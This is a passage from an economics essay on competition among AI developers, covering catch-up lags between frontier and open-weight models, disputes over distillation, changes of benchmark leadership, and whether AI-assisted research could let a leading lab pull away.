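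They therefore considered fees set by law. A fee that was the same for every size of lead reduced growth from 2.5 to 2.1 percent a year because it discouraged leaders. A fee that rose with the size of the lead restored growth to 2.5 percent.

Licensing can fail even when both firms could gain from it. In Bessen and Maskin's model, the leader does not know how much its rival's research will cost. Suppose a license is worth 30 to a rival with low costs and 20 to one with high costs, and there is an 80% chance that the rival has low costs. A fee of 30 brings the leader 24 on average, since a high-cost rival would refuse it, while a fee of 20 brings 20. The leader therefore charges 30, and a high-cost rival does no follow-on research, although it would have accepted a lower fee that still left the leader better off than no deal.

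AI developers sell access more often to customers than to rivals, but rivals are hard to exclude. A rival can buy access like anyone else and train its own model on the outputs, a practice called distillation. Restricting access slows this copying but reduces sales, so a leader has to decide how much revenue to give up for the extra protection.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses how an established developer sets a licence fee and decides how open to make its model, meaning how much it discloses to help a business customer adapt it. These disclosures also make it easier for the customer to switch to a new competitor later. As keeping the customer becomes more valuable, the developer at first becomes less open to avoid helping the competitor. It becomes more open again once the customer's experience with its model makes switching less likely, and eventually it also cuts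 its fee to encourage more use.

If a rule required full openness, a developer that would have kept its customer by charging a low fee might therefore raise the fee while it can, because it expects the customer to leave anyway. The customer might then put less work into adapting the model, even though the model is easier to adapt. The rule does harm overall if this early loss exceeds the later benefit of an easier switch to the competitor.

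## How quickly AI rivals have caught up with leaders

In all of these models, the value of a lead depends on how long rivals take to copy it. Benchmark scores and release dates now give a rough estimate of that time for AI. In 2026, the best Chinese models and the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were mostly four to eight months behind the best American ones. Some popular tests showed a gap of only a month or two. The leading American companies have usually been closer to each other. On one index, first place changed hands nine times between March 2023 and September 2026.

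### How methods spread

Published papers describe an idea and give some evidence that it works, but they leave out most of the data, engineering and failed experiments behind it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI's publications and hiring pointed towards reasoning models before it released o1, and that every major lab was publishing related research by mid-2024. Rivals therefore had a head start when o1 appeared, which helps explain how DeepSeek could release R1 so soon afterwards.

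A released product such as o1 shows rivals that an approach works and that customers want it, but not how to build it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computing power used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Even a rival that understood a new method on release day would have to train a new model, which might take three months. Copying therefore has a minimum delay, as in Nelson and Phelps's first rule, and a four-month lag is not much longer than one training run.

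Staff who change employers bring unpublished know-how, such as which experiments are worth running, but not their old employer's computing power. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller labs such as Mistral, but many move the other way. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Meta hired heavily for its Superintelligence Labs in 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, Meta's best model was about seven months behind the frontier in April 2025 and less than five months behind a year later. By August 2026, the gap had grown back to about six months. Hiring may have helped Meta narrow the gap at first, but Meta also had far more computing power than most followers.

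When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run, modify or sell the finished model. The weights do not include the training data or the full training method, so a company that downloads the model cannot easily produce its successor, but it can still take customers from the leaders. By August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues, the hosting company Fireworks alone was processing over 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled in late March.

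*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that if every developer of closed models stopped improving them, each would still lose about 41 percent of its market share in a year to improving open-weight models. The capability gap between the best closed and open-weight models roughly halved between February 2024 and May 2026, which the paper estimates would raise the yearly loss to about 66 percent.

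### Distillation and the dispute about it

Distillation passes on abilities that a model shows in its answers. When DeepSeek released R1, it also trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's outputs. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9 percent.

A distilled model tends to do worse outside the tasks its makers had in mind, particularly on questions that need broad knowledge. Distillation also does little to give a lab the means to train models by trial and error, which the lab needs to make a model that can reason across many kinds of task. A rival cannot distil a model that its developer keeps private.

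Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, about 25 times the number needed to distil R1. Google has made a similar complaint. According to Fast Company Middle East, one actor allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out how it works.

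Even if the accusations are correct, they do not show how much the rivals gained. Epoch's essay estimates, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold. That would probably not be enough to close the gap, because in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. The two Chinese companies also spent much more on experiments than on their final training runs. A firm that relied mainly on copying would need fewer experiments, though some of this money may have been spent on working out how to copy.

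In Gan's calibration, copying accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. The spending figures suggest that followers do substantial research of their own, but the figures do not measure how much of their progress comes from it.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) looked for the effect of distillation in benchmark trends. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another average of many tests, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, despite having less computing power. Distillation could explain this, but following may also be easier than leading, and labs may have trained for the kinds of task in the index. The comparison also covers only the two Chinese labs that improved fastest, which may have been lucky.

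The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3, Moonshot's July 2026 flagship model, is so much weaker at cyberattacks than at other tasks. Heavy training for popular tests could produce the same pattern.

American companies also have a commercial interest in this dispute. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that the companies' chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw these models as a serious competitive threat.

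### How far behind the followers are

Most published estimates measure the calendar lag. Epoch AI averaged the daily lag for open-weight models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, runs its own tests, some of them private. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model released in June. There are figures for cyber abilities from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

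| Follower | Date | Lag, months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability | January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, cyber | August 2026 | 4–7 | Semafor |
| Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models, general ability | average since 2023 | 7, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
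| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | about 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, general ability | July 2026 | about 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, cyber | July 2026 | about 4 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, general ability | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01 |

The open-weight and Chinese rows overlap heavily, because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models.

The next table compares individual labs, also using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. It gives the number of months between each model's release and the release of the first model, from any developer, that scored at least as high.

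| Developer | Early 2026 model | Lag, months | Mid-2026 model | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 1.8 | Claude Fable 5 (June) | none, took the lead |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 2.3 | Gemini 3.7 Flash (August) | 5.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 (February) | 3.0 | Grok 4.6 (August) | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark (April) | 4.6 | Muse Spark 1.2 (August) | 5.9 |
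| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January) | 5.7 | Kimi K3 (July) | 4.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Plus (February) | 8.2 | Qwen 3.8 Max (August) | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (April) | 8.5 | V4 Pro, new version (August) | 6.2 |

In February 2026, Anthropic and Google were each about two months behind OpenAI. By the end of August, Anthropic led, OpenAI was less than a point behind, and Google had fallen to third among the American labs. Google, xAI and Meta were no closer to the frontier than the best Chinese labs, and Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Google's best model. Google's entry came from its "Flash" line of smaller models, so the comparison may overstate how far behind Google was.

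Individual entries are less precise than they look, because the frontier moves in jumps. If Meta's August score had been a tenth of a point lower, its lag would have been 7.8 months instead of 5.9. The change between the two halves of the year is more convincing, because all three American followers fell further behind while all three Chinese labs moved closer.

### Why the measures disagree

A model's measured lag can vary widely between tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index after only 3.4 months. CAISI's tests put it about six months behind, and Epoch's scores almost seven. For Kimi K3, scaling01 found a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index. Axios reported that on Arena, where users vote between models' answers, K3 tied on general text with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released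 a week earlier. K3 also beat every American model there at front-end coding. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

One cause is saturation, which happens when every good model scores close to 100 percent and a test can no longer separate them. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, but on a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent. An average that includes many saturated tests will therefore make a follower look closer than it is. Percentage gaps also don't show how long a follower would need to catch up. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reports that the Stanford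 AI Index 2026 puts the best Chinese model 2.7 percent behind the best American one. Closing that gap could take a month or a year.

Developers can also train for the tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro appeared about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, compared with eight on CAISI's. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. This difference is probably the strongest reason to think that the shortest published lags are too short. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

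Release dates don't show a leader's full lead because labs have their models before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but most customers could not use a comparable model until Fable 5 came out in June. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch's index. Kimi K3 came out almost five months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview and scored about four points below that estimate. Moonshot must also have had K3 for some time before releasing it, so the difference between the two labs' internal delays is unknown. OpenAI also held back GPT-4, which finished training 218 days before its release.

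The measured lag also depends on the statistical rule. Epoch AI gets its four-month figure by counting an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better, so uncertainty about the scores shortens the measured lag. If Epoch instead requires the open model to score higher, the lag is six months.

Disagreements about whether rivals are catching up faster have similar causes. Cloutier and colleagues claim that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They date the era of AI agents from Claude Opus 4.5, which open models matched in 4.8 months, compared with 8.5 months for the first reasoning model. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks, and open models took six months to match it. If the era is dated from GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time has fallen by less than a third.

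By contrast, Epoch AI found that the average open-weight lag rose from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026. The two findings may be compatible, because Cloutier and colleagues measure from a breakthrough, whereas Epoch averages the lag over every day. Rivals could copy each breakthrough faster and still be as far behind on average if breakthroughs came more often. In the agent era, OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era.

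Extending such trends gives conflicting forecasts. scaling01 calculates that Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's.

### Who has led since 2023

The next table lists every change of leader on Epoch AI's index, starting with GPT-4, which Epoch treats as the first frontier model in its data.

| Leader | Took the lead | Days in the lead | Leading models |
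|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | March 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
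| OpenAI | December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | 84 by 1 September | Claude Fable 5 |

OpenAI led for 81 percent of this period, Anthropic for 16 percent and Google for 3 percent. The median completed lead lasted 84 days. In eight of the nine changes of leader, the new leader was less than three points ahead, which is often about the margin of error on a single score. The exception was o1-mini, which began the era of reasoning models with a lead of more than six points. If the unreleased Mythos Preview counted from its announcement in April 2026, Anthropic would have taken the lead then and lost it 16 days later to GPT-5.5 Pro.

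A different company leads by revenue. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* tracks sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of code. Between February 2024 and May 2026, the top company by weekly revenue changed 11 times, but Anthropic led in 106 of the 116 weeks.

Anthropic usually earned the most on OpenRouter, while OpenAI usually had the highest-scoring model. Cloutier and colleagues suggest that, later in the period, Opus 4.5 was more useful than GPT-5.2 despite its lower scores because Anthropic had built better software around its models, especially the coding tool Claude Code. OpenRouter is a narrow market that leaves out the companies' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, and large negotiated contracts.

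This separation doesn't fit most models of races, which assume that the firm with the best technology earns the most. If customers also pay for good software and reliability, a developer can lose the technical lead for several months without losing much income, and it has less reason to fear each new AI model from a rival.

### How quickly leads fade

On OpenRouter, a typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96 percent within a year. Newer models from rivals take about four fifths of the lost share. A frontier model's share halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but does not decline in translation. Technical leads are evidently worth most where customers can use the extra ability.

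Rivals also release models frequently. Over its life, a leading company's flagship faced between 48 and 74 rival releases of similar or greater ability, more than one every two weeks. Its own maker released between 7 and 19 successors. With so many releases, the effect of any single one is hard to measure. A model's share fell by about 23 percent in the four weeks after a comparable rival appeared, but it also fell by 21 percent in the rare months without one. The paper therefore attributes losses by tracking which models gained the share.

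The median gap between a rival's frontier release and Anthropic's was one week. Rivals released 22 frontier models in 116 weeks, so if Anthropic had timed its releases at random, the typical gap would have been three to four weeks. The shorter gap suggests that Anthropic timed its releases in response to rivals, but the evidence is weak because it covers only eight releases.

In similar cases on Epoch's list of leaders, OpenAI retook first place from Google after 16 days in April 2025 and after 23 days in December 2025. Nobody can copy a new model and train a competitor in three weeks, so OpenAI must have had its models nearly ready. Like the alternating leads in the release game described earlier, these quick reversals reflect parallel research and the timing of releases rather than fast copying.

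A developer's technical advantage lasts much longer than a single model's market share. One study covered 47 releases that moved a developer up relative to the five leading developers. On a scale where the frontier advances by about one unit a year, the gain fell from 0.51 units to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. A developer can therefore fall to second place within weeks and still keep much of its gain.

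These figures imply that about 6 percent of an advantage disappears each month, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 12 percent. Gan's gap equation has the same form, and its calibrated copying rate of 10.6 percent a month falls within that range. The 6 percent estimate may overstate copying, because some of the initial gains were probably measurement errors that later scores corrected.

### How the theories compare with this record

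After GPT-4, 17 more models set a record on Epoch's index, and the company already in the lead made eight of them. This puts *q*, the last winner's chance of winning again, at about 0.47, or 0.40 without o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, which were variants of existing models. Either value rules out the extreme case in Aghion and Howitt's model, where the leader always loses its place.

The average also hides a large difference between companies. OpenAI followed 8 of its 13 records with another, while an OpenAI model ended every completed lead by Anthropic or Google. OpenAI therefore seems to have had a lasting advantage of its own, rather than one that passes to each new leader. A high *q* makes winning more valuable only if winning itself improves the winner's chances of winning again. If OpenAI would have kept its staff and computing power after a defeat, a single win was worth little more than the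 profit it brought.

The frontier advanced by 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index before reasoning models and by 14 points a year afterwards. Yet open-weight models' lag behind the frontier has stayed at three or four months on average, much as Gan's equation predicts. The lag would also have stayed the same if copying took a fixed amount of time, or if followers' own research had sped up as much as the leader's.

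No Chinese or open-weight developer has yet taken first place on the index, which is consistent with Gan's result that copying alone cannot reverse a lead. Anthropic overtook OpenAI after being more than five months behind the frontier in September 2025. By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic's scores were rising by at least 18 points a year at the time, compared with 14 for OpenAI. This fits the requirement that a follower progress faster than the leader to pass it. It is only a partial test, because outsiders cannot separate a lab's own research from what it has copied.

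AI developers that fall slightly behind show no sign of giving up, unlike followers under ε-preemption. In August 2026, eight developers had models within about six months of the frontier. This suggests that the theory's central assumption, that two firms cannot both make a profit, has been wrong for AI so far.

Several other predictions remain untested. Scores measure developers' progress but not their effort, so they cannot show whether the replacement effect or the efficiency effect is stronger. Short leads cannot show whether copying speeds up or slows progress, because the step-by-step model allows for both. Three and a half years is too short to test Deng and colleagues' result that an incumbent eventually loses its place.

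The most important missing measurement for any pause is how long rivals would take to catch up with a leader that stopped. Measuring this would require a leader to stop for months while its rivals continued, which no leading developer has done. scaling01 forecasts that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview about 11 months after its announcement, but this assumes that American labs keep advancing and supplying new methods to copy, so it probably understates how long catching up would take during a pause.

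## Whether AI-assisted research makes a lead grow

In the simple version of Gan's gap equation, the leader's research speed does not depend on how good its models are, so copying eventually holds the gap at a resting level. This could change as AI models do more of the research. A leader with a better model could then work faster, which would soon give it a better model still. AI researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement. Whether it would let a leader pull away depends on how strong it is compared with copying. Many people conclude that it will, and Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a "decisive advantage" that companies could gain by automating research first.

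### The condition for a growing lead

Suppose two firms have the same staff, skill and computing power, but one has a slightly better model. Let *F* be the capability of the follower's model and *F* + *G* that of the leader's. A firm's research speed, *f*, rises with the capability of its own model, and copying closes a share *δ* of the gap each month. The gap therefore changes at a monthly rate of

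*f*(*F* + *G*) − *f*(*F*) − *δG*.

When the gap is small, the leader's extra speed is about *f*′(*F*) × *G*, where *f*′ is the research speed gained from one more point of capability. The rate of change is then

(*f*′(*F*) − *δ*)*G*.

A small lead grows if *f*′ is greater than *δ* and shrinks if it is less.

Gan's calibration can illustrate this condition, although Gan uses it for a follower with much weaker research. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at 1 as at 0, and it speeds up exponentially in between, so *f*′ is ln 10 (about 2.3) times the current speed. Since *δ* is 0.106 a month, a small gap grows once research speed passes 0.106/2.3, or about 0.046 a month.

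| Research speed, share of the scale per month | *f*′, per month | What happens to a small gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.028 | Halves in about 9 months |
| 0.025 | 0.058 | Halves in about 14 months |
| 0.046 | 0.106 | Stays the same |
| 0.100 | 0.230 | Doubles in under 6 months |

The leader in Gan's main scenario starts out advancing at 0.012 a month and takes 18 months to reach the top of the scale. It passes the threshold after nearly 12 months, when it is only 28 percent of the way up. If its rival had equal resources, a small gap between them would shrink to about 55 percent of its original size by then, and grow over the last six months to about one and a half times its original size. These figures are illustrative, because Gan assumed the tenfold speed-up and inferred *δ* from other people's judgements about the American lead over China. If copying closed 5 percent of the gap a month,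 the threshold speed would be less than half as high.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Two firms with equal resources work at the same speed when they reach the same capability. If their computing power is constant and neither copies, the follower reaches every level a fixed number of months after the leader, however strong the feedback is. Copying shortens the lag, and so does growth in computing power, because the follower reaches each level with more of it than the leader had. In Gan's scenario, an equally equipped follower that started one month behind would end a day or two behind, even though the gap in capability had widened by half.

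So if the lead in months matters, a better model is not enough to make it grow. The leader would also need something its rival lacks, such as more computing power. A lead of a few days could still be valuable if the gap in points matters instead, because near the top of Gan's scale the leader covers about 8 percent of the scale in a week.

### The fast follower

The calculation assumes that each firm does research only with its own models. The economist Parker Whitfill has objected that a follower could use the leader's. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to help build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to help build GPT-8. If it then releases GPT-8, a fast follower can use it to build its own equivalent of GPT-9 without paying for the earlier steps. If the follower spends the money it saved on a bigger training run, it could take the lead.

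Both firms' research speeds in the gap equation would then depend on the leader's model, so they would cancel out. The gap would shrink by *δG* a month no matter how much AI speeds up research.

The usual reply is that a leader can keep its best models to itself. Suppose the model it sells is always *H* points less capable than the one its own researchers use. A follower more than *H* points behind will use the released model for its research, so the leader's extra speed is about *f*′*H* instead of *f*′*G*. If *f*′ is constant and greater than *δ*, the gap grows only until it reaches *f*′*H*/*δ*. With *f*′ at twice *δ*, a leader whose released model is 5 points behind its internal one ends up 10 points ahead of the follower. If *f*′ is below *δ*, holding back models does not preserve a lead over an otherwise equal firm unless it also slows copying.

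A leader could also sell narrow models that are little use for research, sell finished products instead of access to the model, or limit how much each customer can use. Limits on use might matter a lot, because running AI models as a research team takes a lot of computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. A follower that could buy access to GPT-8 might therefore not be able to afford enough of it. A leader could also forbid customers to build competing models, but the dispute over distillation suggests that such bans are hard to enforce. Neither a ban nor a limit on use would help if someone stole the model's weights.

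A model that a leader holds back earns nothing from customers in the meantime, and frontier models lose their market share quickly. After four months, a rival may already sell something similar. Waiting is worthwhile only if the extra research speed is worth more than the lost sales, which becomes more likely as *f*′ rises. Strong feedback could therefore make leaders more secretive. They already hold models back for a while, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

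### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the strength of the feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent group that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

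They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. METR's best guess, which it calls substantially uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

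These figures allow a rough estimate of *f*′. Suppose Anthropic's speed rose from 1 unit of capability a year to 1.9, and AI caused 80 percent of the increase. AI then added 0.72 units a year to its speed while its capability rose by about 1.9 units. That is about 0.38 units a year of added speed for each unit of capability, which makes *f*′ about 0.03 a month. If its speed had risen to 2.8 instead, *f*′ would still be only about 0.04. Both values are well below Gan's *δ* of 0.106, so by this estimate a small lead between equal firms would still shrink.

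Developers' technical gains have faded by about 6 percent a month, which supports the same conclusion. That rate already includes any help the developers got from their better models. But both figures are averages over a period when AI did less of the work than it does now. *f*′ could be rising quickly, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

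Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes rivals could copy some of what makes its research fast, which is a reason to doubt that its advantage would last if the information got out.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous blogger, suggests a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration: the company may have started large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI and got the same benefit. OpenAI's progress on the public Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not speed up then, but roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration, since AI agents were not good enough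 at the time. If Anthropic's acceleration had the same cause, it is an example of a follower catching up and has little to do with recursive self-improvement.

This explanation is plausible for the start of Anthropic's acceleration, though METR thinks other causes also contributed. It is harder to assess for the later months because outsiders see only part of that progress. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos. Adding its unreleased models makes the faster trend clearer and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

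Another dispute concerns computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

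By this formula, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double progress with the same research compute. If research compute also doubled, researchers would need to be only twice as productive. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent. The extra compute would still be an indirect result of better AI, but only a firm that could afford it would benefit.

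Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if METR's assessment is right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and more training compute, so if methods alone double the pace of overall progress, they must improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, researchers must be four to nine times as productive. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final estimate is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve.

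Cotra thinks the effect could compound rapidly and, if naively extrapolated, would lead to superintelligence within a year. But if a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity only doubles the pace of progress, as in the same calculation, a slightly better model gives a leader only a slight advantage in research speed. For a lead to grow, each improvement in models would have to raise researchers' productivity by a very large factor.

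### Google's experience and a test of automated research

Outsiders know less about Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that the documentation for the lab's Gemini 4 Argon model lists Google's warning thresholds for automated and accelerated AI research as not reached. FutureSearch estimated a roughly 30 percent chance that Google would report crossing one by late 2027.

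*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent progress. The article uses the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could matter without crossing Google's thresholds, for instance if it only made up for ideas becoming harder to find. A remark in an interview is also weak evidence of how large the effect has been.

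If AI has sped up Anthropic's research more than Google's, that might be an early sign of a leader pulling away. Between February and August 2026, Google fell further behind the frontier, but the best Chinese labs moved closer to it. If better models were giving the leader a decisive advantage, the Chinese labs should not have gained ground.

AI still does badly at doing research on its own. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents can now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to check, but struggled in a test with open-ended questions. The agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors rejected both results.

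These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because a tool can save researchers a lot of time without being able to replace them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, though people still supervised this work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

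The failures suggest a limit on the feedback for now, though two papers are a small sample. As long as people have to supply the most important ideas, a leader's pace depends on its researchers as well as its models, and its researchers can leave for a rival. If models learn to supply those ideas, *f*′ could rise sharply, and estimates based on 2026 would no longer be reliable.

### Computing power

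Equal firms are a useful test case, but a real leader may have other advantages. Suppose extra resources give it *s* more points of research a month than a follower would produce at the same capability. When *f*′ is below *δ*, a small gap then settles at

*s*/(*δ* − *f*′),

instead of *s*/*δ* without feedback. With *δ* at 0.106, an *f*′ of 0.03 makes the resting gap about 40 percent wider, and an *f*′ of 0.08 makes it four times as wide. So AI-assisted research can magnify a leader's other advantages long before it is strong enough to make a lead grow by itself.

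Computing power is the clearest of these advantages. Gan assumes that doubling it makes research 41 percent faster, and Tadepalli's formula gives 37 percent for doubling research compute. Computing power may matter more as AI does more of the research, because a firm with more chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments.

Over the past year, Meta's large supply of computing power did not bring it to the frontier, while Moonshot and Alibaba came closer to it with much less computing power than the American leaders. Computing power evidently helps, but differences in how well companies use it and in what they can copy have often been large enough to offset an advantage in computing power.

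### Revenue

An advantage in computing power can grow if better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and so for better models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calls this cycle a flywheel. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the part of 2026 the figures cover, it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold.

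The same figures show how quickly a revenue lead can disappear. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. At those rates, Anthropic could start with a fifth of OpenAI's revenue and catch up in about a year and a half. OpenAI started with more revenue but grew more slowly, which suggests that revenue doesn't reliably reinforce itself.

The cycle can break at several points. Todd notes that competition from open-weight models pushes prices down, so a better model may not earn much more. In the OpenRouter data, the company with the best scores is not always the one that sells the most. A follower can also buy chips without relying on sales if investors expect it to succeed, or if it belongs to a company as rich as Google or Meta. Revenue probably matters most when investors become cautious, because a developer without sales would then have to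 cut its research first.

### User data

A popular product also produces data that rivals can't buy. When a programmer accepts, corrects or rejects a model's work, the developer learns what the model did wrong and can use that to train the next one. A better model would then attract more users, who would produce more data. Anthropic's rise fits this account, since its coding tool, Claude Code, was popular before the company took first place on Epoch's index. But Claude Code may have been popular because the models behind it were already good at programming.

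Other cases count against a strong effect. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in June 2026 even though ChatGPT had a huge number of users. Google and Meta, which have billions of users across their other products, were still well behind the frontier in August. Rivals can also get some of the benefit of a leader's data through distillation, because the answers from the leader's models reflect what those models learned. Data about how people use AI agents for long tasks may be more valuable than records of ordinary chats, because it is harder to get in other ways. Developers publish little about how much usage data improves their models, so this is the least certain of the three advantages.

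## Why racing developers move faster than they would jointly choose

Each developer has reasons to hurry, because more computing power, revenue and user data would help it in the next round. When several hurry at once, they may all move faster than they would if they decided together, since each takes business from its rivals, partly duplicates their research and bears only part of any danger it creates. But customers often gain more from an innovation than they pay for it, so developers may invest too little, and racing can bring investment closer to the right amount.

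### One extra research project

Suppose a discovery would be worth $30 million to whichever lab makes it. A research project costs $10 million and has a 50 percent chance of success, so a lab working alone expects a profit of $5 million. If a second lab starts an independent project, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 75 percent. If both succeed, a coin toss decides who gets the reward. Each lab expects a reward of $11.25 million, or $1.25 million after costs.

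The second lab expects a profit, so it joins. But its project raises the expected value of the discovery by only $7.5 million, less than the $10 million it costs. The other $3.75 million that the second lab expects to earn is money the first lab would otherwise have expected to earn. The project adds so little because in one case out of four both labs succeed, and the second success is worth nothing. The labs' combined expected profit falls from $5 million to $2.5 million.

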